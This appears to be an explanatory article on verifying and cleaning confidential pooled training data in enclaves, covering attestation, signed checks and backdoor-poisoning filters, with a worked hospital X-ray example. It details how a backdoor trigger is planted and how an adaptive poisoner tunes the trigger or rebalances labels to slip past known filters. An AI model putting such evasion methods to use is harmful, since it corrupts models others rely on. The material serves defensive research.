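# Checking and cleaning pooled training data inside trusted execution environments when no party may see it

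## Why pooled data must be checked without anyone seeing it

Confidential data pooling lets several organisations train one machine-learning model on their combined records without showing each other those records. Hospitals want it for patient files and banks for transaction histories, because no single institution holds enough examples and law or competition stops them from sharing the raw data. One way to do it uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is an area of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. Each organisation that supplies data, called a contributor, encrypts its records before sending them. The records are decrypted only inside the enclave, where code reads them without any person seeing them.

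Hiding records from people also hides errors in them. Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018) described this problem as a paradox in *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*: "data confidentiality is in conflict with model accountability". If only a dataset's owner can look at it, nobody else can notice that it is wrong, and a contributor can more easily slip in bad examples on purpose. Gu and colleagues first made this criticism of systems in which the data never leave their owners. They then built an enclave system, CalTrain, and conceded that it had the same problem.

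Enclave code can still run a blind check, which is a test on a dataset no other party may read (a hidden contribution). People see only the test's permitted output, the verdict, which may be as short as "accept" or "reject". Somebody has to set the acceptance criteria beforehand, meaning which tests run, with what thresholds and against what reference data.

### Five hospitals

Suppose five hospitals, A to E, each contribute 20,000 chest X-rays, with a label on every X-ray and a table of patient fields. Of the 100,000 records in the pool, 60,000 are labeled "normal" and 40,000 "pneumonia". The model owner, whose model trains on the pool, wants a classifier that tells the two apart.

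Someone at hospital E has planted 200 records. Each is a chest X-ray of a patient with pneumonia, with a small bright square added in one corner and the label changed to "normal". They make up 1% of E's contribution, 0.2% of the pool and a third of 1% of all records labelled normal. A model that learns the association will still classify ordinary X-rays correctly, but it will label any X-ray with the square normal, whatever the lungs look like. A radiologist who opened one of the 200 records would see at once that the label was wrong, but the pool's terms don't allow outside radiologists to open any of them.

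### From the hospital to the training run

Hospital A first encrypts its films with its own key and uploads them to ordinary cloud storage, which need not be trustworthy because it holds only ciphertext. In CalTrain, the encryption also produces an authentication tag, a short code that the enclave later uses to verify that the data came from someone with A's key and that nobody changed them on the way.

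Before it releases the key, A asks for attestation, a signed statement from the hardware of which code is running in the enclave. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), which used an enclave to test a proprietary Google model on secret prompts, describes how this works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a signing key, and publishes certificates for the matching public key. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before passing control to it. The hash is a fingerprint that changes if the code changes. The chip signs a report of these hashes, known as measurements. The report includes a number that A has just supplied, so that an old report can't be replayed, and a fresh public key from the enclave, which A uses to open an encrypted channel that ends inside that enclave.

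A measurement alone doesn't show what the software does. If the developers publish the source code and a build procedure that reproduces the same file bit for bit, hospital A, or an auditor it trusts, can rebuild the software and compare measurements. A still has to trust the manufacturer for the processor's microcode and firmware, which are closed. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from the internet standards body IETF, calls the enclave the attester, its report the evidence, whoever checks the report the verifier, and hospital A the relying party. One of its examples is a healthcare system that refuses to send patient records to a machine not known to be in a good state.

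If the measurements match, A sends its key down the channel. This becomes laborious with many contributors and several enclaves, so *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) adds a key distribution service, which also runs in an enclave. Contributors attest the service, then send it their keys. When training starts, the service attests the training enclaves and passes the keys only to those that run the correct code with the agreed configuration.

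The code inside the enclave then verifies the tags, discards anything from an unregistered source and decrypts the rest. The contents should be checked at this point, before training, but CalTrain had no such check. It could only trace bad data after training. The system stored a vector, computed by the finished model, for every training record. When a user reported a wrong prediction, it looked up the training records nearest to that input and identified who had sent them. Those contributors then had to hand over the originals. The prototype was also less private than the design suggests, since participants released their labels unencrypted, and Gu and colleagues assumed the attestation step instead of performing it because of an Intel licensing issue. Chen and colleagues devote only one sentence to checking data, asserting that enclaves can check a dataset's trustworthiness.

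### What attestation proves

When all this works, every hospital knows which program will read its films but learns nothing about anyone else's. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which uses an enclave to relay traffic between software agents and language models, describes the limit of this check on the code: "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". Someone must still read the source behind a matching hash to know whether the code is good.

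The gap is wider for data, because there is no published source to read. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe a similar limit for programs that fetch data from the web. Such a system can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that it rained. The authentication tag on hospital E's upload likewise shows only that the records came from E and arrived intact. The 200 planted films pass this check because someone at E added them before encryption.

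Attestation also assumes that the parties have agreed on the code. Gu and colleagues assume that participants agree on the training algorithm beforehand and can validate the data-processing steps, model architecture and training settings before they release any secret. Later systems relax this requirement for the model owner's benefit. Chen and colleagues run secret training code in a sandbox without network access, and Trask and colleagues let a party redact parts of its code as long as those parts call only functions on an approved list. Where the parties do review all the code, they also see the data filter, so a contributor who means to cheat can study it before preparing the data.

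### Who takes part, and what they may want

Plenty of bad data comes from carelessness. While testing CalTrain on VGG-Face, a public collection of celebrity photographs, Gu and colleagues looked through the 1,000 images listed for one actor. Only 49.7% were correct pictures of him, 24.3% apparently showed someone else, and the links to the other 26.0% were dead. A hospital with hurried record-keeping could contribute similarly flawed data in good faith. An intruder on an honest hospital's network could also send poisoned records through the hospital's legitimate channel.

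A free-rider wants the pooled model without contributing anything of value, so it sends dummy data. Hayes and Ohrimenko (2019), in *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, propose a release rule that they expect to discourage this. The server gives a party the pooled model only if that model makes fewer errors on the party's own validation data than a model trained on the party's data alone. It is not clear that this rule would deter free-riders, because a party could submit junk for training and genuine records for validation. Its own model would then be very poor, and the pooled model would easily beat it.

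A party that poisons the pool can gain from the harm. Hayes and Ohrimenko imagine a bank that joins a pool for a mortgage-approval model and alters its records to link rejection with a customer's race or gender. The other banks then reject those customers, and the malicious bank takes them on. In their experiments, they split public datasets among ten simulated parties and assumed a trusted server. In credit-card data, the share of single men the model predicted would default rose from 11% to 23% when 5% of the training records, or half of one party's data, were contaminated. The pooled model still outperformed the local ones, so every party would have accepted it. Comparing the parties' data distributions and cross-validating each party's data did not remove the contamination. The same motive applies to Hospital E, but its share of its pool is 25 times smaller than that 5%, so these figures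 do not carry over.

The model owner wants clean data more than anyone, but also wants to keep the model and its training code secret. Chen and colleagues warn that the owner could write training code that leaks private records, or collude with one contributor to learn about another. They also consider the company that runs the training service, which might plant backdoors in its components, and the cloud provider, which might tamper with the host operating system. Enclaves are designed to keep both out, though whoever launches an enclave can still switch it off. Trask and colleagues describe the trust that is still required as a bet that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude. That description leaves aside physical and side-channel attacks on the hardware.

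### Poisons, and the errors of a filter

Poisoning means supplying training data meant to make the trained model fail or misbehave. Hospital E could relabel thousands of pneumonia films as normal so that the classifier misses the disease. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) that poisoning that makes a model worse overall usually shows up in standard performance figures.

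The 200 films with the square are harder to notice because they plant a backdoor, behaviour the model shows only when an input contains a chosen trigger. NIST dates the technique to BadNets, a 2017 attack that added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker wanted, much as someone at E has done.

A clean-label poison doesn't need a false label. E could take films of healthy lungs, label them normal, and add a faint pattern to each so that the model learns to treat the pattern as a sign of health. The label looks correct to any human reader, so opening the record might not reveal the poison. NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples to take effect.

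An adaptive poison is designed by someone who knows the filter it must pass. If E knows that the enclave rejects films with a patch above a certain brightness, it draws the square just dark enough to pass. According to NIST, methods for cleaning training data rely on the insight that poisoned samples typically differ from regular ones. An adaptive poisoner tries to shrink whichever difference the filter measures.

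A filter can wrongly flag a sound record (a false positive) or miss a bad one (a false negative). Suppose a filter catches all 200 planted films and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,800. It then flags 1,198 records, of which 998, or about five in six, are sound.

### What is lost when nobody can look

In an ordinary project that would be a good result. An analyst would open the flagged films, notice the white square after a handful, search for it, and restore the 998 films without it. In the enclave, where no one can look at the films, all 1,198 must be kept or removed together unless someone wrote a finer rule in advance. The clean films among them are likely to be the unusual ones, from an old scanner or a rare kind of patient, and hospitals pool data in large part to get that variety.

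The analyst would also call the source. Here, hospital E can still open its own films, but it is the party under suspicion, and a list of the records that failed would show it how to get past the checks next time.

Blind checking also makes it harder to set the cut-off for suspicious records. People who clean data commonly sort the records by suspicion score, look at a few on either side of the cut-off, and move it until the mistakes seem tolerable. In a blind check, someone has to choose the cut-off beforehand, from other data or by rule of thumb. Even the CalTrain demonstration relied on people looking at the data. The system's search returned several suspicious neighbours for one misclassified photograph, and Gu and colleagues could tell that some were women's faces filed under a man's name because the dataset was public and they opened the pictures. Most of the filters that an enclave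 could run come from researchers who could also look at their data.

### The contrast with federated learning

Federated learning is the better-known way to train on data that their owners will not share. A coordinator sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on its own films and sends back only an update, the resulting changes to the model's parameters, to be merged with the others. The coordinator can therefore check only the updates, and E's update mixes the effect of E's 200 films with that of the other records E trained on. The coordinator could ask E to run a filter locally, but E controls the machine and can skip the filter or fake the result. Allen and colleagues note that federated learning ensures the integrity of neither the contributed data nor the computation, and that it gives lower accuracy than central training and requires more communication. Chen and colleagues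 also cite attacks in which a malicious server reconstructs private data from the updates.

Code in an enclave that holds the whole pool can read all 100,000 films and compare E's with A's, which federated learning does not allow. This depends on the enclave's design. Chen and colleagues keep a federated layout inside their enclaves, with a separate component for each dataset owner, so a filter in one component would read only that owner's records.

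## Format, range and summary-statistic checks with signed results

An enclave that holds the whole pool can start with the checks a data engineer would run on any delivery of records. These checks take little compute, need no machine learning and mostly catch honest mistakes. Because contributors can read the rules beforehand, a hospital can run the checks on its own records and fix any failures before uploading.

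### Schema, range and consistency

A schema check compares the structure of each record with an agreed description. For the five hospitals, the description might require one greyscale image of a minimum size, a label of "normal" or "pneumonia", the patient's age as a whole number and a date in a fixed format. The code counts the records that fail. The check will catch a hospital that swapped the day and month in its dates or wrote "PNA" for pneumonia. Hospital E's 200 planted films all pass, because someone made them from ordinary films in E's archive and gave them a permitted label.

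A range check sets limits on individual values. *PraaS* (Akkus, Rimac and Chen, 2024) describes a system for proving facts about hidden datasets, and gives the example of an age column that should hold positive whole numbers below 100. In hospital data, this rule would reject newborns recorded as age 0 and patients aged 100 or over. The other parties might learn only that 31 rows failed, and would have to guess whether those were typing errors or valid ages.

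A consistency check compares fields within a record. In the PraaS example, the code recomputes each patient's body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A patient who weighs 70 kg and is 170 cm tall has a BMI of 24.2, so a recorded value of 42.2 fails. If one hospital entered heights in inches, nearly all its rows fail, which suggests a unit error. The check only tests whether the fields agree, so it doesn't catch an invented height and weight recorded with the matching BMI.

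A rule of this kind might still expose the planted films if the patient table includes a discharge diagnosis. If the attacker changed the label to "normal" but left the pneumonia code in the table, comparing the two fields flags all 200 films. It also flags patients whose first film was clear and who developed pneumonia later in their stay. An attacker who has read the rule will change both fields, and the comparison will then miss the planted films.

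### Missing values and duplicates

To check for missing values, the code counts the empty cells in each column and compares their share with a limit, perhaps 5%. It also has to detect missing values stored as numbers, since some record systems enter an unknown age as 999 or 0. A range check catches 999, but 0 is a valid age for a newborn, so the code also needs a limit on how often any one value may occur. Dropping incomplete records is risky when nobody can see which ones they are. If emergency admissions tend to have incomplete forms, the pool may lose most of its emergency patients.

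The code finds duplicates by hashing each record and looking for repeated hashes. One of the ready-made PraaS functions confirms that no item occurs twice before it draws a sample. Within one contribution, hashing catches a free-rider who copies 2,000 films ten times to make 20,000. Across contributions, it can find a film that travelled with a patient from hospital A to hospital B. Nobody has cheated in that case, but the duplicate would distort the results if one copy went into training and the other into the held-out set, the data kept back to test the finished model.

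Cryptographic hashes match only exact copies. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that a slight change in a text's wording gives a quite different hash, even if the meaning is identical. Changing a single pixel of an X-ray has the same effect. Perceptual hashes tolerate such small changes because they give similar images similar codes. But chest X-rays all look rather alike, so a loose threshold would match images of different patients, and nobody could open a matched pair to check.

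E's planted films show 200 different patients, so they don't duplicate one another. If the attacker also carelessly left the unaltered originals in the contribution, a perceptual hash would detect 200 pairs of nearly identical films with opposite labels.

### Comparing declared and computed statistics

Each hospital can declare some facts about its contribution, such as the number of films, the share labelled pneumonia and the mean age, and the enclave can recompute them. A mismatch reveals a truncated upload or the wrong file. The check won't catch a hospital that poisons its data and then computes the declared figures from it, because the figures will match. To check more than this, the enclave needs a reference from elsewhere, such as a patient register or the other hospitals' data.

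Suppose the ages in E's contribution have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 18. If E's 20,000 patients were a random sample from a population with a known mean age, their own mean would typically differ from it by about one standard error:

18 / √20,000 ≈ 0.13 years

Now someone sets 200 of the ages to 100. If those patients averaged 55 before, the mean rises by

200 × (100 − 55) / 20,000 = 0.45 years

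This gap is about three and a half standard errors, which chance alone would produce in fewer than one sample in 2,000. A count of patients at each age would show the change more clearly. If the ages follow a bell curve, about 20 patients should be exactly 100 years old, but there are now about 220.

A general test of a distribution can be less sensitive than a count of the values where the change occurs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative shares of two distributions. Here that gap is 0.99 percentage points, just below age 100. Even with a perfect reference distribution, this barely exceeds the usual 5% significance threshold, which is 0.96 percentage points for 20,000 rows.

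Summary-statistic checks rarely have a reference to compare against. Two honest hospitals can differ in mean age by several years because one serves a university town and the other a coastal area with many pensioners. With 20,000 rows each, almost any real difference is statistically significant, so a strict test would reject honest contributors. If the hospitals agree to tolerate a difference of five years, one of them could falsify more than 2,200 ages to 100 and still pass.

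The planted films carry the real ages of 200 real patients, so neither the mean age nor the count at each age reveals them. Their labels do change the class counts. If 59% of E's films are truly normal, the 200 false labels raise the share labelled normal to 60%, an increase of nearly three standard errors. But nobody outside E knows its true share to within one percentage point, and the attacker can restore 59% by leaving out about 490 genuine normal films.

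Statistics that combine columns are little better at catching bad data. Suppose pneumonia patients are on average ten years older than the others. Moving 200 of their films into a group of 12,000 labelled normal raises that group's mean age by 0.17 years, about one standard error, which looks like chance. A free-rider can pass checks on the patient table even more easily, by generating 20,000 rows of random ages with the expected mean and spread.

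### How PraaS lets a third party trust the result

Suppose hospital E runs these checks in an enclave and tells hospital A that its data passed. Attestation assures E, which started the enclave and sent it the data. Hospital A has only E's word for the result, because E could forward a genuine attestation together with an invented output. PraaS, short for Proof-as-a-Service, links the two in six steps:

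1. E requests an enclave that runs a published function, such as an age-range check. Both hospitals can verify its code through the attestation.
2. As the enclave starts, it generates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself. It puts a hash of the public key into a field of the attestation, which the hardware then signs.
3. E verifies the attestation and encrypts its dataset with a session key. It encrypts the session key with the enclave's public key and uploads both.
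4. The enclave decrypts the dataset, runs the function and signs the output with its private key. The signed output contains a hash of the decrypted dataset, the result and a hash of the result. For functions written in Python, it also contains a hash of the script, because the attestation then covers only the general-purpose code that runs scripts.
5. E recomputes the hash of its dataset to confirm that nobody altered the upload. It then sends A the attestation, the public key and the signed output.
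6. A verifies the attestation, confirms that the public key matches the hash inside it, and uses that key to verify the signature on the output.

Hospital A does not need to contact the enclave, which may have shut down long before. One attestation can also support many results, because the same key signs them all. This suits data that arrives continuously.

Because E receives the result first and decides whether to pass it on, it can try several versions of its dataset and forward only the proof that looks best. In a pool, the contributors could prevent this by having the shared enclave run the function and log every attempt. E must read the function's code to check that it doesn't copy patient records into the output. Akkus and colleagues concede that hidden channels in such code can be especially hard to detect. They also suggest that owners limit the number of functions they allow on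 a dataset, because several outputs together may leak information that no single output does.

Akkus and colleagues measured the system on a rented Azure machine with two virtual processor cores. Drawing a uniform sample from 5 million hashes, with proof, took 267 seconds. Encrypting the data took 31 seconds, and sending it to the enclave and decrypting it there took nearly all the rest. The sampling and signing took less than a quarter of a second. For streams, the enclave computed statistics such as means and percentiles on batches of 200,000 integers a second and returned each signed result in under 820 milliseconds, fast enough to keep up with the incoming data. The client and server ran on the same machine, so these times exclude real network delay.

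In the sampling test, the owner hashes its records locally and sends the enclave only the list of hashes. The enclave draws a random sample from the list, and the owner then provides the matching records. The proof shows that the draw was fair, but not that the list was complete or that every hash on it belongs to a real record.

### Larger datasets and GPUs

PraaS runs in Intel SGX, a type of enclave with limited protected memory and no access to a graphics processor (GPU). *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) moves the computation into a confidential virtual machine with 40 virtual cores and an Nvidia H100 GPU. A small SGX enclave remains as the controller. It starts and attests the virtual machine, has sole administrative access to it, and signs the final certificate. The checking code runs without network access and can read the dataset but not change it.

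A CACTEE certificate contains hashes of the checking code, its inputs and outputs, and the software that ran it. It also records the machine's apparent location and an estimate of the energy used, neither of which anyone could recompute later from the data. Location could matter to a hospital whose patient files are not allowed to leave the country. The system estimates location from the cloud provider's own information, address databases and network delays, and Akkus and Rimac warn that the estimate may fail near a border.

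They certified six public datasets:

| Dataset | What the code computed | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set (images) | Image metadata | 6.5 GB | 8.5 minutes |
| COCO 2017 validation set (images) | Number of images containing various objects | 0.8 GB | 7.4 minutes |
| Fallout 4 voices (audio) | Audio metadata | 0.3 GB | 41 minutes |
| OpenOrca (text) | Number of distinct system prompts | 3.2 GB | 2.7 minutes |
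| OpenThoughts (text) | Summary of each column | 3.6 GB | 2.7 minutes |
| The Stack, Rust and Swift files (code) | Counts of licences and comment languages | 6.2 GB | 3 hours |

The time depended far more on the computation than on the size of the data. The COCO run goes furthest beyond format checks, because a neural network, YOLOv3, examined the content of every picture. A pool of hospitals could use a similar network to confirm that each file shows a chest, which would stop a free-rider from sending unrelated photographs. E's planted films would still pass, because they are genuine chest X-rays. The certificate would show that the network ran and what it returned, but not how often it was mistaken.

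### Matching the checked data to the training data

Hospital E could submit 20,000 clean films for checking, obtain a signed result, and then upload a version with the 200 planted films for training. The signature would still be valid, but it would cover the clean films, not the version used for training. PraaS includes the dataset's hash in the signed output, so a buyer who later receives the data can hash it and compare. In a pool of hidden contributions, no other party receives E's films, so the training enclave has to make the comparison. It hashes the films it has decrypted, looks for a signed result from the agreed function that contains the same hash, and does not train if there is none.

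*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) produces two signed statements that together link a model to a property of its training data. One pairs the property, such as the ratio of men to women, with the dataset's hash. The other, called a proof of training, contains hashes of the finished model, its architecture and the dataset. If the dataset hashes match, the model was trained on data with the stated property. Laminator also hashes each file while reading it into protected memory, so the machine's operator can't swap the file between hashing and training.

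Duddu and colleagues tested the first kind of statement in an SGX enclave on two public datasets, a census table and a collection of face photographs. The enclave computed the distribution of race and sex in the whole dataset and for each label. Hashing and signing added 0.36% to the running time for the census table and 2.05% for the photographs, mostly because the enclave had to hash 100 megabytes of photographs. The baseline was the same job in an enclave without signing, so these percentages exclude the time added by the enclave itself.

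Laminator's method is harder to apply when a dataset is too large for protected memory. The training code must then fetch records in random order from a disk that the machine's operator controls, and the operator could change a record after the check. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) solves this by measuring each record as the code reads it and adding it to a multiset hash, a running value that depends on which records the code has read and how often, but not on their order. A check that reads the records in sequence can therefore produce the same value as a training run that shuffles them, provided both read each record the same number of times. The prototype, which uses a confidential virtual machine and an H100, added less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

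Preprocessing after the check, such as shrinking every film, also changes the hash, so it no longer matches even though nothing is wrong. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) handles this with a chain of signed records. Each processing step produces a record with hashes of its input, code and output, and an auditor confirms that each step's output hash equals the next step's input hash. A hospital that skipped the cleaning step would leave a gap in the chain. Guo and colleagues note that ordinary attestation typically contains no hash of the dataset, because the data may not be available when the enclave starts.

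VerifiableFL uses a Merkle tree to detect changes to the dataset. The software splits the data into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes those hashes together, level by level, until one root hash remains. Changing any block changes the root, and the software can verify one block without rehashing the whole dataset. In a disk benchmark, this verification cut reading speed by 62%. The data provider combines the root with a random number, called a salt, and commits to the result.

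The salt protects data that an outsider might guess. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which also has parties commit to private inputs before a computation starts, claims that hashes of private values reveal nothing about the values. This is reasonable for an X-ray image but false for a patient's age hashed without a salt, because anyone can hash every number from 0 to 120 and see which one matches.

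Guo and colleagues built VerifiableFL for federated learning. Its secure environments, called exclaves, prevent tampering but do not hide the data from the machine's operator. They would suit hospital E's own server, but not a shared cloud machine whose operator must not see any films. Guo and colleagues had to emulate part of the design because a full version needs changes to AMD's firmware. In one experiment, they used a classifier to remove toxic text from each provider's share of a Wikipedia dataset. This took 257 seconds per provider and added 2% to the training time of a small language model. The experiment measured speed, so it gives little evidence of how much toxic text got through.

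Even if the hashes match, the model may also have been trained on data other than the checked data. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes an append-only chain of records that certifies that a model came from a declared stream of data, with no undeclared updates. The hospitals' training code could serve the same purpose if every party had reviewed the code and it accepted only registered contributions with a matching signed result.

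### The Citadel++ claim

Chen and colleagues, who describe a training system called Citadel++, assume that "the trustworthiness and usefulness of datasets can be efficiently checked via TEEs" (trusted execution environments) without violating confidentiality, but they do not test this. Akkus, Rimac and Ruichuan Chen, who wrote PraaS, also co-wrote Citadel++, so PraaS is the natural place to look for evidence.

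The PraaS measurements support the claim of efficiency, at least for simple functions. Confidentiality depends on what the function returns. Differential privacy limits how much an output can reveal about any one record, but Akkus and colleagues leave its use to future work. They offer no evidence for trustworthiness. The functions they built draw samples, look for repeats, compute statistics on integers and count the items in four training datasets. The age and BMI checks appear only as illustrations, and no experiment used a dataset with false or malicious records.

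The case for usefulness is weaker still, because PraaS partly contradicts it. Akkus and colleagues write that one can't always determine a dataset's utility before it is shared and used, since utility often depends on the application. They suggest prospective users write their own functions to estimate it, but did not build one.

Related systems make narrower claims. Duddu and colleagues rely on certificates from outside organisations to establish a dataset's origin and its suitability for a task. Guo and colleagues state that detecting poisoned data before training is not one of their goals, and instead offer proof that an agreed filter ran. On this evidence, an enclave can prove with little overhead what a particular function returned for a particular dataset. Testing the stronger claim, that the functions catch faulty data, would require planting known faults in a dataset, running the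 functions on it inside an enclave and counting how many they caught. Neither PraaS nor CACTEE reports such an experiment.

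## Outlier, spectral-signature and activation-clustering filters

Hospital E's 200 planted films can pass every format, range and summary check, so the enclave also has to compare the films with one another. An outlier filter scores each record by how much it differs from the rest and removes those with the highest scores. No person has to open a record, so an enclave could run the filters below unchanged. The supporting experiments were all run outside enclaves, on public datasets that the researchers had poisoned themselves.

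### Classical outlier tests

In the formulas below, x is a list of numbers that describes a record, such as the brightness of each pixel. The average of x over all records with the same label is μ, and the average for the other label is μ′. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) covers five tests, which in their usual form score a record by:

- its distance from the class centre, ‖x − μ‖, which is high for a film unlike the average of its class (the sphere test);
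- its distance along the line between the two class centres, |(x − μ) · (μ − μ′)|, which counts only differences in the direction that separates normal films from pneumonia (the slab test);
- its distance from its k-th nearest neighbour, ‖x − xₖ‖, which is high for a film with few similar films around it;
- its training loss, −log p(y | x), where p is the probability that the trained model gives to the record's label y, so a label that surprises the model scores high;
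- its reconstruction error, ‖x − VVᵀx‖, where V holds the main directions of variation in the data, so a film that can't be rebuilt from common patterns scores high. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, finds these directions.

None of these tests suits the planted films well. If the enclave scales each film to 224 × 224 pixels, a 10 × 10 square changes only 100 of 50,176 values, and ordinary differences between patients are far larger. The slab test measures along a more useful direction, because the planted films really show pneumonia and should lie towards the pneumonia centre, but films of healthy patients with old lung scars may lie there too. The loss test can only work early in training, because once the model has learned to associate the square with "normal", it predicts the false label confidently and the loss is low.

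The cut-offs can also remove a lot of clean data. In the experiments in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, the attacker could add up to 3% poisoned data, and each filter removed 5% of every class. In the hospital pool, the same cut-off would remove 3,000 normal films and 2,000 pneumonia films.

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), which defines the sphere and slab tests, distinguishes fixed filters from data-dependent ones. A fixed filter takes its class centres from a source the attacker can't influence, while a data-dependent filter computes them from the data it is checking. A large enough group of poisoned records can therefore pull a data-dependent filter's centre towards itself. An enclave that holds only hidden contributions has to use a data-dependent filter, unless the hospitals also supply a clean reference set.

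### The spectral-signature algorithm

A neural network's inner layers can separate films that look alike in their raw pixels. At each layer, the network turns a film into a new vector of numbers, called a representation, which later layers use to work out the label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for poison in these vectors:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
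2. Pass every record with a given label through the network and save its representation, R(x), at a chosen late layer.
3. Compute the average of these representations, R̄, and subtract it from each one.
4. Stack the results in a matrix with one row per record and find its top right singular vector, v. This is the direction in which the representations vary most.
5. Score each record by its squared projection onto that direction, ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
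6. Remove the records with the highest scores, taking 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned records.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The backdoor works only if the network learns to respond to the white square, and the method relies on that response. Everything else in the planted films points to pneumonia, so the square is the best clue to their false label, and training strengthens the response to it. This response shifts all 200 representations in the same direction.

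Let Δ be the difference between the average planted representation and the average clean one, and let ε be the planted share of the class. The shift then adds this much variance in the direction of Δ:

ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

If this outweighs the natural variation in other directions, v points roughly along Δ and the planted films get the highest scores. Suppose the planted films lie 10 units from the clean ones. If they make up 10% of the data, they add a variance of 9, but 200 planted films in 60,000 add only 0.33. A natural difference between patients with a variance of 4 would hide the 200 films but not the 10% share.

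Tran and colleagues prove that the filter separates nearly all the poison if ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. This condition requires a gap of about 11σ for a 5% share and about 42σ for the planted films. The filter may still work at smaller gaps, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They took images from one class, such as aeroplanes, added a small mark (a single pixel, an X or an L) and labelled them as another class, such as birds. They did this for eight pairs of classes, each time adding 250 or 500 marked images, equal to 5% or 10% of the target class's original images.

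The poisoned networks still classified 92% to 93% of ordinary test images correctly, but they put most of the marked test images in the attacker's class. In one example, adding marked plane images to the bird class raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. This fits the explanation that a shared mark stretches the data in one direction.

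The main results cover 16 runs. In nine, the filter removed every poisoned image. In the worst run, it missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, yet the retrained network misclassified only 2.0% of marked test images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. The filter failed on raw pixels, so it needs the learned representation.

These results are strong, but the smallest share tested was 5% of a class. The planted films make up a third of 1% of the normal class, one-fifteenth of that share.

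### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also train a first network on the suspect data, but they look for a separate group of records within each class. They save each record's representation at the last hidden layer and compress it to ten numbers. The k-means algorithm then splits each class into two groups, placing each record in the group whose average is closer.

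The algorithm always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the code must still check whether one of them is poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues propose three ways to check.

The quickest method is to compare the sizes of the two groups. In tests, clean classes split roughly in half, with 70/30 the most uneven split, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85/15. A group is therefore suspicious if its share of the class is smaller than the largest share the attacker could plausibly control.

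A second measure, the silhouette score, is high when two groups are compact and far apart. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned classes scored higher, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.09 and 0.10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports worse results, with many sets of clean images scoring at least as high as sets that contained images with backdoor triggers. Those triggers exploited weaknesses left by ordinary training, so the test did not involve planted poison.

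The third and most reliable way is to remove one group, train a new network without it, and use that network to classify the removed records. The group is probably clean if most records get their original label back, and probably poisoned if most get some other label. In the tests, the ratio of original labels to the most common other label was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones. A new network trained without the white square should classify the planted films as "pneumonia".

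Activation clustering distinguished poisoned from clean images with nearly 100% accuracy in a handwritten-digit dataset with 10% poison, compared with 58.6% for clustering on raw pixels. However, digits and road signs are easy cases, and the poison made up at least 10% of the class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that a subtler trigger, such as a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10, can leave poisoned and clean representations too close to separate.

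### SPECTRE's robust covariance estimate

The spectral-signature filter fails when the poison adds less variation to the data than clean records already have in some other direction. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by estimating how the clean records vary, then rescaling the data so that they vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. For example, clean films might have a standard deviation of 20 units in one direction, because patients' chests differ in size, and 1 unit in a second direction, where the planted films lie 8 units away. The first direction dominates before whitening, but afterward the planted films lie 8 standard deviations out in the second.

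SPECTRE uses a robust estimate of the variation because an ordinary estimate would include the poison, and whitening would then shrink the signal the filter needs. It measures the covariance (how the numbers vary, separately and together), drops records that increase it more than a bell curve would allow, and repeats until no such records remain. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case in which the filter cannot reduce the share of poison without this robust step.

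The number of records the estimate needs grows with the square of the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 representations have 4,096 dimensions and each class has only 5,000 images, so SPECTRE first compresses the representations to a smaller number of dimensions, which it chooses automatically. After whitening, it scores each record on several of the most stretched directions together, giving more weight to those stretched most.

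Hayase and colleagues compared the three filters on CIFAR-10. The poisoned images were trucks with one coloured pixel, labelled "deer". Each filter removed 1.5 times as many images as there were poisoned ones.

| Poisoned images | Compared with 5,000 clean deer | Attack success with no filter | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
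| 500 | 10% | 94% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| 250 | 5% | 89% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| 125 | 2.5% | 63% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| 62 | 1.2% | 33% | 0 | 2 | 59 |
| 31 | 0.6% | 8% | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 15 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Clustering had an advantage in the comparison because the code specified which of its two groups contained more poison. It still removed less than a quarter of the poison when 5% of the data was poisoned.

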